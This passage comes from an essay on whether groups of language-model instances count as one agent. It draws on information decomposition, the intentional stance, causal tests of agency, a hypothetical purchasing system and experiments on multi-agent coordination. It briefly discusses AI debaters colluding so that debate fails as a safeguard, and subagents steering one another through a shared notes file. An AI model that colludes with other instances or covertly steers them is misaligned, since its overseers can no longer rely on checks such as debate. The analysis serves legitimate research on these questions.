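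The last row of the table has the same form as the company's rule to buy only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair. There are four unknown amounts (redundancy, synergy and two kinds of unique information) but only three equations, so researchers have to define one of the amounts separately. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source figures, which gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 of synergy. Another defines synergy as how much one could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either input on its own, which gives 0.31 bits. Two researchers who know the rule completely can therefore report different amounts of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the second calculation and notes that some of the requirements behind rival definitions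 are incompatible.

### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used these ideas to test whether groups of language-model instances are more than collections. In the experiment, ten instances each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. They cannot communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

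The game is hard for instances that all think alike. Suppose the target is 87. Ten identical players who keep halving the range all guess 25, then 12, then 6, then 9, for totals of 250, 120, 60 and 90. Their total is always a multiple of ten, so they end up alternating between 80 and 90. To reach 87, they have to make different guesses, for example with seven players guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

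Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 instances, 200 in each of three conditions:

- In the Plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- In the Persona condition, each instance also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, instances had characters and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

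Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, and called the group's total error *V*. The "practical criterion" compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the members' separate deviations *Xₖ* predict it:

*I*(*V*;*V′*) − Σ *I*(*Xₖ*;*V′*)

A positive result suggests synergy, but a negative one is inconclusive because the sum can subtract the same redundant information up to ten times. A separate test, "emergence capacity", measures the synergy in what each pair of members reveals about the pair's next guesses, and takes the median over all pairs. Riedl also calculated how much three members together reveal about the group's next error, and how much of that information the most informative pair among them misses.

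All ten instances receive the same feedback, so their guesses would move together even if none took the others into account. Riedl therefore compared the results with scrambled data. One method swapped guesses between members within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another shuffled short blocks of rounds, which destroys longer patterns. Riedl also removed time trends, corrected for the fact that short records tend to inflate information estimates, and compared the groups with simulated players that mechanically halved the range.

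On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. The evidence comes from the pooled groups, whose corrected scores were above zero in all three conditions (*p* = 0.02 for theory of mind and far smaller for the other two). Emergence capacity was significant in 37% of Plain groups, 44% of Persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups.

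By contrast, the measure based on three members was close to zero in the Plain and Persona conditions but clearly positive in the theory-of-mind condition (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind prompt turned a collection of individuals into a stable, goal-directed group. In those groups, however, a third member added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided, so the stability came mostly from members moving in line with one another. The groups that looked most unified did not have the most synergy, and they did not win significantly more often.

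Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, and each raised the benefit of the other by about 27%. Neither predicted success by itself. This makes sense because players in the game need to aim for the same total while choosing different numbers.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition.

| Model | Success, Plain | Success, Persona | Success, theory of mind | Practical criterion, pooled *p* |
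|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

All four models passed the pooled test of emergence capacity, including the smallest, whose groups mostly swung back and forth until time ran out. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often identified that the group was oscillating but kept reconsidering its own guess. Riedl had to add a line to its prompt telling it to repeat its last guess if it re-evaluated more than once.

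### Later experiments

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) extended this work by comparing language models with people in the same kind of game, with two to 17 players. The study did not measure synergy, but it measured how groups adjusted after learning the size of their error. A slope of −1 would mean that the adjustment cancelled the error exactly. People averaged −0.77, so they corrected too little, while the models averaged −1.39 and overshot. In the large groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game, which left the other players fewer changing numbers to adjust to. No model did this in any condition. These models, like Riedl's, are well behind current ones, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

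Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran 1,080 episodes of six games with ten copies of a small Qwen model, letting instances see some of the others' past moves. In every game, what an instance saw its peers do helped to predict how it would change its own behaviour. Seeing more tended to help in a number-guessing game where all the players wanted the same total. But in a game where each player could profit from the others' contributions without contributing, groups did best when players saw none of each other's moves, because free-riding spread when moves were visible. Seeing more coupled the instances more closely but left the group worse off, so coupling is not the same as having a common goal.

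### Why integration is not enough for agency

A hallway light with a switch at each end works as an exclusive-or. The positions of the two switches together determine whether the light is on, but the position of one alone gives no information about it. The light has as much synergy as a one-bit system can have, but it has no goals. A program can produce the same synergy with one line of code.

Unlike the light, a program that stores one bit and flips it whenever a 1 arrives has memory. It gets the maximum score for colonial individuality, but it still isn't trying to do anything. A backup disk would score well on organismal individuality, because its contents today predict its contents tomorrow. Riedl accepts that synergy arises in simple systems and is not evidence of sophisticated cognition. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and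 Salti, 2025) applies Krakauer's theory to AI and makes a similar concession about memory, that a system can store its history and predict from it without having a point of view.

The purchasing system's voting rule raises the same problem. Suppose each reviewer is equally likely to approve or reject, independently of the others. One vote shares about 0.19 bits of information with the final decision, two votes share 0.5 bits, and all three share a full bit. By this measure, the panel is much more than the sum of its parts. But the figures would be the same if the company replaced each reviewer with a coin flip, because the extra information comes from the script's majority rule.

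An agent also doesn't need much synergy between its parts. If the three reviewers always voted alike, any one vote would reveal the decision and the synergy would disappear, but the system could still buy laptops just as well. It might be more dependable, since losing a reviewer would change nothing. Riedl and Rosas note that redundancy makes systems robust while synergy makes them fragile. A system that keeps pursuing a goal after losing some of its parts may need a lot of redundancy.

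In Riedl's experiment, every prompt already told the instance to help its group reach a target number, and Riedl chose the group's distance from that number as the quantity to predict. The results show that the instances coordinated around the target, but not whether the group had a goal of its own or ten instances were each following the same instruction. A better test would be to remove three instances halfway through, or change the rules, and see whether the group found another way to reach the target.

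### How the choice of description changes the result

Riedl and Rosas state that the theory does not specify the parts, the target, the time step or the measure of redundancy. Researchers have to choose them, and their choices can change the result completely.

In the earlier exclusive-or example, a researcher could record the first bit and whether the two bits differ, instead of recording both bits. These records contain the same information, since anyone could work out the second bit from them. But the entry for "differ" predicts the next state perfectly by itself, so all the synergy has become unique information even though the system hasn't changed.

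In Riedl's data, which groups formed a whole also depended on the choice of control. The main analysis sorted each quantity into two bins. With three bins and time trends removed, emergence capacity was significant in the Plain and Persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition (*p* = 0.99). Against the simulated players who halved the range, only the theory-of-mind condition was significant (*p* = 0.025). Riedl considers this second comparison stricter and attributes the theory-of-mind condition's earlier nonsignificant result to sparse data, which may be correct.

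The time step matters just as much. The purchasing system's four contexts carry a great deal of information forward from minute to minute, but only the notes file carries information from one order to the next. A researcher who sampled every minute might therefore find an individual made up of instances, while one who sampled every month might identify the notes file as the individual.

Synergy also appears at many levels at once. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that the middle layers of language models process information synergistically, while the early and late layers rely on redundancy. Riedl and Rosas describe the same kind of result for pairs of a person and an AI system, where people with AI help improved even on questions that neither could answer alone. If synergy were enough to make an agent, each reviewer would contain one, all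 the reviewers together would form another, and an employee and a chatbot would form a third whenever the employee asked it for advice.

### What the measures can establish

These measures are better suited to narrower questions than whether something is an agent. Researchers can use them to test developers' frequent claim that a multi-agent system is more than the sum of its parts. They can also change a single prompt at random, as Riedl did, and see whether this changes how the instances coordinate. Riedl and Rosas warn that observed synergy alone does not reveal the mechanism or the cause, and that finding these requires intervening on the system. They also recommend first running any analysis on simple cases with known answers, such as exclusive-or.

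A full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more parts, and OpenAI's group has about 10,000 instances. Researchers usually measure pairs or triples instead and combine the results, but this can miss a pattern that depends on more parts at once. For example, if a next state depends on whether an odd number of ten random bits are 1, knowing nine of the bits doesn't help predict it.

A company with three reviewers may find redundancy the most useful thing to measure. If the price reviewer's vote nearly always predicts the other two, the company is paying for two more reviewers that add little information. It could test the reviewers on proposals whose faults it already knows, to see whether they agree because the deals are good or because they miss the same faults.

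Mutual information can also reveal connections the designer did not intend. Suppose two subagents should be working separately, but one's past actions help to predict the other's next ones, even after allowing for the instructions and data they share. Something probably connects them, perhaps a file that both can edit. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) distinguishes between access, influence and intent, which helps in interpreting such a result. The file's permissions show that a subagent has access to the other's notes. If its behaviour changes when someone alters those notes, that shows influence. Intent depends on the subagents' goals, so the amount of information passing between them does not show whether either wrote the notes to steer the other.

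## Counting agents by what best predicts behaviour

Information measures leave out goals, which are most of what people mean when they call something an agent. Another approach is to assume that a system has a goal, work out what it would sensibly do to achieve it, and check whether it does that. If this predicts the system's behaviour better than the alternatives do, we count it as one agent. We can try this on a single reviewer, the purchasing system or the company that owns it.

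### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for prediction. The physical stance uses the laws of nature. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the stove. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. These predictions can be useful even when they are imprecise. For example, a chess player has many legal moves, but we can use the stance to narrow them to perhaps half a dozen.

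Dennett holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. One objection is that a lectern would then have beliefs. We could predict that it will stay where it is by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew it would stay put, so the stance gives us no new predictive power.

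Dennett argues that belief does not depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the stance to predict us, but they would still miss something real. Countless different finger movements could place an order for 500 shares, and the market would react to all of them in the same way. Someone who tracked only the movements would not see what they had in common. How well the stance works is a matter of fact, even though we can choose whether to adopt it.

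Dennett's later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), extends the idea to any system "whatever its innards", which seems to include groups. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues similarly in *Groups as Agents* that many corporate groups are agents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, if describing groups as agents helps explain their behaviour, that is some evidence that the description is more than a metaphor, though false theories can also explain things well.

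Dennett's reply about the lectern sets a harder test for groups than it first seems to. If an airline raises its fares when fuel prices rise, we could have predicted this by supposing either that the airline wants profits or that its directors do. Similarly, once we know how the three reviewers will vote, the script's rule gives us the result, and attributing a desire to the whole purchasing system adds nothing. The stance is more useful when we don't know the votes, because we might still predict that the system will drop its usual supplier after a price rise without knowing which reviewers will object.

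### A test by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a more exact test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. A mouse that steps right may want the cheese, or it may always step right. To find out, we can put the cheese on the left most of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. A mouse that wants the cheese will start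 going left.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal game, a diagram of what affects what, made up of decisions (the mouse's step), chance variables (where the mouse ends up) and utilities (whether it gets the cheese). Each variable also has a mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of its step is its decision rule. The cheese's usual location is also a mechanism, and if changing it changes the decision rule, the diagram includes an arrow from the location to the rule.

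The test can also separate what a system wants from what it uses as a means. The mouse takes account of the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice.

A thermostat fails the test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training an AI system by reward as an agent, but generally not the trained system, whose behaviour is frozen. Language models are a less clear case because an instance can read that circumstances have changed and act accordingly, even though its weights are frozen.

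### When one agent can stand in for many

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, extends this approach from individuals to groups. It first defines an agent relative to a utility function *U*, which gives every outcome a number. Let *s* be a decision rule and *c* a setting of all the other mechanisms. The rule is a best response if no alternative *s′* does better on average:

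*s* ∈ arg max over *s′* of E[*U* | *s′*, *c*]

A decision rule counts as an agent with utility *U* if it is a best response in every setting *c*. It counts as a non-trivial agent if it also behaves differently in at least two settings when given the same information. By this definition, the mouse is a non-trivial agent and the lectern is not.

To find out whether a group is one agent, we build two models. The detailed one contains all the members, and the simple one has a single agent in their place. Three things connect them:

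- The variable alignment lists which detailed variables each simple variable stands for. No detailed variable can belong to two simple ones, but some may drop out altogether.
- The value mapping translates the values. It might turn three reviewers' votes into one decision to buy.
- The intervention mapping translates changes to the mechanisms. An instruction that makes all three reviewers stricter about price might become a single buyer who cares more about price.

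The simple model is valid if it passes a consistency condition. Write *V* for the detailed variables, *W* for the simple ones, *y* for a change to the detailed mechanisms, τ for the value mapping and ω for the intervention mapping. Then, for every change that the mapping covers:

P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*W* after ω(*y*))

We can predict what a change will do in two ways. We can make the change in the detailed model, let all the members settle into their best responses, and translate the result into the simple model's terms. Or we can translate the change first and let the single agent respond. The condition requires both methods to give the same probabilities. If the members could settle in more than one way, the simple model must have the same possibilities. A simple model that meets the condition is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

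A common goal is not enough to make a one-agent model valid. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so both can keep choosing 0. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 and 1, so the one-agent model misses this possibility. The model becomes valid if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1.

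The method in *Discovering Agents* counts a human and a helpful robot with the same utility as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge as an error. This is a further reason to doubt that a shared reward makes a set of instances one agent.

### A result that rules out agency

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under three assumptions, the whole cannot be a non-trivial agent:

1. The simple model is a valid abstraction, and some change to the detailed system could produce every situation that the simple model can describe.
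2. The translation loses none of the information on which the whole's decision depends.
3. Each part behind that decision has a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two situations. The parts follow the same rules in both, so they respond to the same information in the same way. The translation loses none of that information, so the whole also responds in the same way, but a non-trivial agent would have to respond differently somewhere.

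The translation needs to be lossless because otherwise a change in the system's inputs can look like a change in its preferences. Suppose the simple model records only whether a supplier is good, while the reviewers also see its size and approve only large ones. If large suppliers become rarer, the system will seem less willing to approve good suppliers, although no reviewer has changed its rule.

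The theorem requires some part of a group agent to change its rule, but it does not require the members to be agents. Whether the reviewers change their rules depends on how we describe them. Their weights are fixed, so the same context always gives the same probabilities of approval. If we treat everything in the context as information, each reviewer always follows one rule. If the orchestrator and the script are equally fixed, the theorem applies and the purchasing system is not a non-trivial agent. But we could describe the same system by treating a new line in the notes file, such as "deliveries now take three weeks", as a change in circumstances that the reviewers have learned about. Their rule for judging proposals has then changed, and the theorem no longer applies.

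### The actor and the critic

The clearest case of a new agent at the higher level comes from a common way of training AI systems by reward, in which an actor chooses an action and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's only objective is to choose the action that the critic rates highest, and the critic's only objective is to predict accurately. The critic's utility is −(*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the actual reward and *y* the prediction for the chosen action, so correctly predicting a poor reward gives it the same utility as correctly predicting a good one. Neither part has the objective of maximising reward.

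In a simple example, action A leads to a sunny state 20% of the time and action B does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the state is rainy. The probability of a reward is 0.9 in the sun and 0.1 in the rain. An accurate critic rates A at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 and B at 0.66, so the actor chooses B. Swapping the reward probabilities for sun and rain changes the ratings to 0.74 and 0.34, so the actor switches to A. Together, the actor and critic always find the action with the higher expected reward.

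Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one agent, whose utility is the reward, is a valid abstraction of this actor-critic pair. The simpler model leaves out the critic, and the actor's decision becomes the decision of the whole system. Both models give the same choice for every possible setting of the states and rewards.

The result depends on the critic rating both actions correctly, which the detailed model assumes. The critic's utility doesn't require this, because it scores only the prediction for the action the actor took. If the critic wrongly rated B at 0.1, the actor would keep choosing A and the critic's predictions for A would still be accurate, but the pair would no longer maximise reward. In practice, actors usually try different actions during training, which gives the critic a chance to correct such mistakes.

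Miscounting the agents here can lead to the wrong conclusion about what the system has an incentive to influence. Researchers have a method for identifying a single agent's incentives from a causal diagram, but Kenton and colleagues report a problem raised by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If the diagram shows the critic as the only agent, the method finds no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, even though the system clearly tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a diagram with one combined agent would give the right answer, and the later proof shows why that diagram is legitimate.

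### Five countries and three voting rules

Actor and critic fit together exactly. To study looser groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from pollution at home, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total. In symbols, citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility

*a*ᵢ*q* − *b*ᵢ*q*² − *d*ᵢ*Q*²

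where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ differ between citizens. The researchers lowered the citizens' *a* values by varying amounts, as taxes or advocacy might, and calculated where the votes would settle.

The simple model replaces the citizens with five agents, one per country, each with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then tested the model's predictions on 500 new changes. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its original level.

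| Voting rule | Change in error | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | −95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | −88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | +9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences and the country adopts the level of pollution with the greatest total benefit. Each citizen then pays an amount equal to any benefit the others lose because of that citizen's report. A citizen who exaggerates could change the result but would have to pay for the change, so citizens do best by reporting honestly. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one agent's utility, so a country that maximises the sum is mathematically a single agent. The remaining error comes from the neural network.

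Under median voting, each citizen names a level and the country adopts the middle one. No such proof exists for this rule, so the low error is an empirical finding. Under the random dictator rule, the country picks one citizen by lot and does what that citizen wants. Each dictator is an agent, but the country draws a new one each time. Part of the error is due to chance, since no model could predict the draw. The result shows that this attempt to treat the countries as agents failed, but another attempt might succeed.

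Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* helps explain why honest reporting matters. When members misreport their views to get their way, as reviewer C could by calling a fair price unfair, the group may form false beliefs, and treating it as an agent won't help us predict its behaviour. VCG payments remove the motive to misreport, so we can learn little from the simulation about groups whose members bargain or mislead one another.

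The voters were similar under all three rules, so much of the difference came from how each rule combined their preferences. In a composite system, the scaffold combines them. A script that added up honest scores from three reviewers and chose the supplier with the highest total would make the system behave like one buyer. A script that gave each order to a randomly chosen reviewer would make it more like three buyers taking turns, unless the reviewers wanted nearly the same things. The purchasing system's script is closer to median voting. With only two options, the median of three votes is whichever option at least two reviewers chose.

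The company can't assume it will get the same 88.6% improvement, because the simulated citizens were already agents with stable preferences and voted on a single quantity. The reviewers may not be agents, and their questions can depend on one another, which produces List and Pettit's voting paradox.

### Trying it on the purchasing system

A test of the purchasing system would start with a detailed model whose variables include the request, the facts about suppliers, the proposal, the three votes, the notes file and the order. The simple model would have one buyer, perhaps with a utility that falls as price and delay rise.

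The company would then make changes that the system could discover. It might raise the usual supplier's prices, have a supplier deliver late for a month, or tell the system that speed now matters more than cost. It could also change the system's parts, by replacing a reviewer or requiring three votes instead of two. The simple model would first need an assumption about how such a change affects the buyer. For instance, requiring a third vote might make the buyer more cautious.

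The company would fit the single-buyer model to half of these trials and use it to predict the other half. The model should predict better than the assumption that nothing will change, a model of the script and the reviewers' usual voting habits, and a model in which the orchestrator is the only agent and the reviewers are obstacles. If the single-buyer model correctly predicted 90 orders out of 100 and the orchestrator-only model predicted 91, there would be little reason to count the whole system as an agent.

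The company could also change the situation so that a means no longer serves its apparent end. Suppose the system pays extra to use a nearby supplier, apparently because it delivers quickly. The company then announces that its own lorries will collect all orders and that every delivery will take two days. If the system wanted speed, it should stop paying extra. If it keeps paying, the preference has some other source.

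Nobody appears to have run such a test on a system like this. The results on fixed parts, the actor and critic, and VCG voting are mathematical proofs, and the simulation contains no language models. Jørgensen and colleagues offer only proposals for language models. One is to use the theory to check whether instances that debate each other for a human judge have started to collude. If they had formed a collective agent with some other aim, the debate would no longer be a safeguard. Another is to look for goals that emerge when instances interact through messages or shared memory.

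The theorem about fixed parts would give only limited assurance in the debate case, because it rules out collective agency when the debaters don't adapt, and the worry is about debaters that do. The theory also describes behaviour only after the instances have settled into a stable pattern. Instances that learn from one another may instead cycle indefinitely, which the current models do not capture.

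### Utilities that fit anything

Jørgensen and colleagues point out a loophole in their definition of an agent. If a system is indifferent between all outcomes, everything it does is a best response. A constant utility therefore fits any behaviour, and by the first definition everything is an agent. The requirement of non-triviality excludes systems that never change, but a system that changed its rule for no good reason whenever the market moved would still pass with a constant utility. The definition must also require that the utility help predict what the system does, which is more or less Dennett's answer to the problem of the lectern.

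Even utilities that do make predictions are hard to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of another mouse, which runs towards a piece of cheese. The mouse might want this piece, any piece, or any kind of cheese. It might want to eat the cheese now, secure it for later, or just stop being hungry. We can add a further condition to any goal that fits and get a slightly different goal that fits the behaviour so far equally well. In a maze without cheese, every path is as good as any other, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just as a cheese-seeker would. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system and cannot be objective.

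Experiments can separate some of these goals, but others will always remain. In composite systems, doubt about the goal can lead to doubt about which parts belong to the agent, whereas a mouse is one agent whichever cheese it prefers. The purchasing system's orders might fit the goal of getting good laptops, which suggests one agent that includes the reviewers. They might equally fit the goal of getting two approvals, which suggests that the orchestrator alone is the agent and the reviewers are part of its environment.

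Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that when agents reason about each other, the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the other mouse thinks about the first, and so on. The pollution model could handle 1,000 citizens because their preferences followed a simple formula, but nobody has such a formula for the ten thousand instances in OpenAI's group.

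*Explaining collective agency* accepts that we identify agents by interpreting them, but argues against treating a collective as a black box and ignoring what happens inside it. A system in which one instance secretly decides everything could produce the same orders as one in which four instances deliberate. This objection applies less to the causal test than to the plain intentional stance, because the causal test lets us intervene on the parts. In the first system, replacing each reviewer in turn would soon show that only one affected the orders.

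### Agents made of agents

Under this approach, more than one level of a system may count as an agent. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of the same behaviour may be about equally good, and that one pattern does not rule out another. For example, a company, its departments and its employees may all be predictable as agents.

Jan Kulveit, who made the comparison with the aspen grove, considers this normal. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Claude, describes "superagents" composed of "subagents", where it is useful to take the intentional stance towards both. Kulveit thinks that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems, much as people lacked a theory of conflict and cooperation before game theory. Such a theory should meet three requirements:

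- It should represent agents at every level by the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent.
- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the superagent gains agency at its members' expense.
- Its objects should have something like beliefs and goals.

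*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* partly meets the first requirement, since its detailed and simple models are of the same kind. It handles conflicts between levels less well. No detailed variable can belong to two simple ones, so a single model cannot show a company's decision and its purchasing department's part in that decision as belonging to two different agents. We can switch between the two levels, but we can't show a conflict between them in one diagram.

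A review published with *Hierarchical Agency* gives a small example in which two players are each agents but do not form a group agent. Each player can choose heads, choose tails or flip a coin, and both flip. A player might do this because it believes the other would anticipate any definite choice. Flipping can then be that player's single best option, so it makes sense to attribute an intention to the player. But no goal could make two coin flips the single best option for the pair, because at least one definite combination, such as heads and tails, would do as well or better. If both had chosen heads, the pair could have had an intention too.

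### Is there a single right count?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argue that each depends on such a choice.

1. An agent needs a boundary, but we can often draw several. The physicist Niels Bohr's example was a person with a stick, who may use it as an extension of the hand or hold it as an object.
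2. An agent must be the source of its actions. Whether a causal model identifies it as the source depends on which variables the model includes.
3. An agent has goals, but every system fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have exactly that aim.
4. An agent adapts, but we have to decide which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense and not in another.

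The reviewers and their notes file were an example of the last problem. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument without a formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as one possible basis.

Once we fix the variables, the changes to consider and the accuracy we need, it is a matter of fact whether one agent or several predict the system better. Similarly, there is a right answer about a passenger's speed once we choose whether to measure it relative to the train or the ground. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the choice can depend on what we want to know. A finance director who wants to know what the purchasing system will do if prices double has good reason to try a model with one buyer. An engineer deciding which reviewer to replace needs a model that includes the individual reviewers.

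If both models predict behaviour well, we should not add up their agents, because that would count the same decisions twice. We can count a pack of cards as one pack or as 52 cards, but not as 53 things. Similarly, if a purchasing system qualified as one agent and its four instances also qualified individually, it would contain one agent at one level and four at another, not five in total.

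## Whose goal is it?

A model that treats the purchasing system as a single buyer may predict its orders well without showing whose preference they express. Suppose the system has bought from a supplier called Northgate ten times in a row, although two rivals made equally good offers each time. If it picked at random among the three suppliers, it would choose the same one ten times in a row only about once in 20,000 tries. Something evidently favours Northgate, but the orders alone don't show what it is.

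### Five sources of one pattern

- The employee may want Northgate and say so in every request. The goal is then the user's, and the system just carries it out.
- An engineer may have written the preference into the scaffold, for instance with a script that always lists Northgate first.
- Every member may have it, if their shared model picked up a good opinion of Northgate in training.
- It may be a goal of the whole. The system's records, rules and division of work would then keep orders going to Northgate, and if one part stopped favouring it, the others would correct that part or work around it.
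- It may be a regular outcome that nobody aims at.

The notes file alone can produce a regular outcome. After the first order, Northgate is the only supplier with a delivery record, so the reviewer that checks records approves it more readily than its rivals. Each new order lengthens the record. No instance has the goal of favoring Northgate. If the process restarted with an empty file, a different supplier might get the first order and then keep winning.

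These sources can overlap. If the script copies the employee's request into all four contexts, the user's goal may also become a goal of every member. But a system's goals need not match its user's. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent's goals emerge from its training data, the rewards used in later training, its standing instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, and that the resulting goals are not a copy of either the user's or the maker's.

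### Reasoning from parts to wholes

A system's goal can't be reliably inferred from its members' goals. Suppose all four instances want the laptops to arrive by Friday, but each reviewer rejects any proposal with a small flaw. The system is slow because the orchestrator has to start again after each rejection. The members' goals can't be reliably inferred from the system's behavior either. The ten orders from Northgate don't show that any reviewer prefers Northgate, because the delivery record could explain them.

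*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart the individual and population levels can be. In its game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few encounters. It has a reason to match its current partner, but no reason to bring about agreement across the population. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of very different sizes.

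They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. Populations almost always settled on one word, but often not the one the agents' first choices suggested. Some populations exaggerated a leaning that single agents already had, and others developed one when single agents were neutral. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". With "her" and "his", agents from all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, yet two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his". When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the populations grew.

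For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the process with an equation:

*dxₖ/dt* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ* *xⱼ* *Pₖ*(*i*,*j*)

Here *xₖ* is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*,*j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* moves to memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term accounts for agents leaving state *k* and the second for agents arriving in it. The equation describes only meetings between pairs and has no term for a population-level goal, yet it predicts where large populations end up. This is a good reason to call the population's arrival at its favoured word a regular outcome that nobody aims at.

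*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a related effect in groups of nine agents that request one of several services. In one condition, all nine members of a group received the same random number, and in another, each member received a different number. Both conditions used the same numbers and prompts and differed only in how these were grouped. In two models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups whose members had different numbers wasted less of the available capacity. We could therefore learn little about how well the groups did from the 216 individual choices in each condition unless we also knew who was grouped with whom.

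### Groups without a common aim

Members can also have reasonable goals that do not combine into a goal for the group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and no built-in common goal. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users competed for something scarce: a budget of computing tokens, time on machines that test code before a release, appointments at a full clinic, or a say in a group's food order or travel booking. They compared a single coordinator instance that served every user with teams of agents that could message each other.

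| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: patients booked successfully | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the food orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

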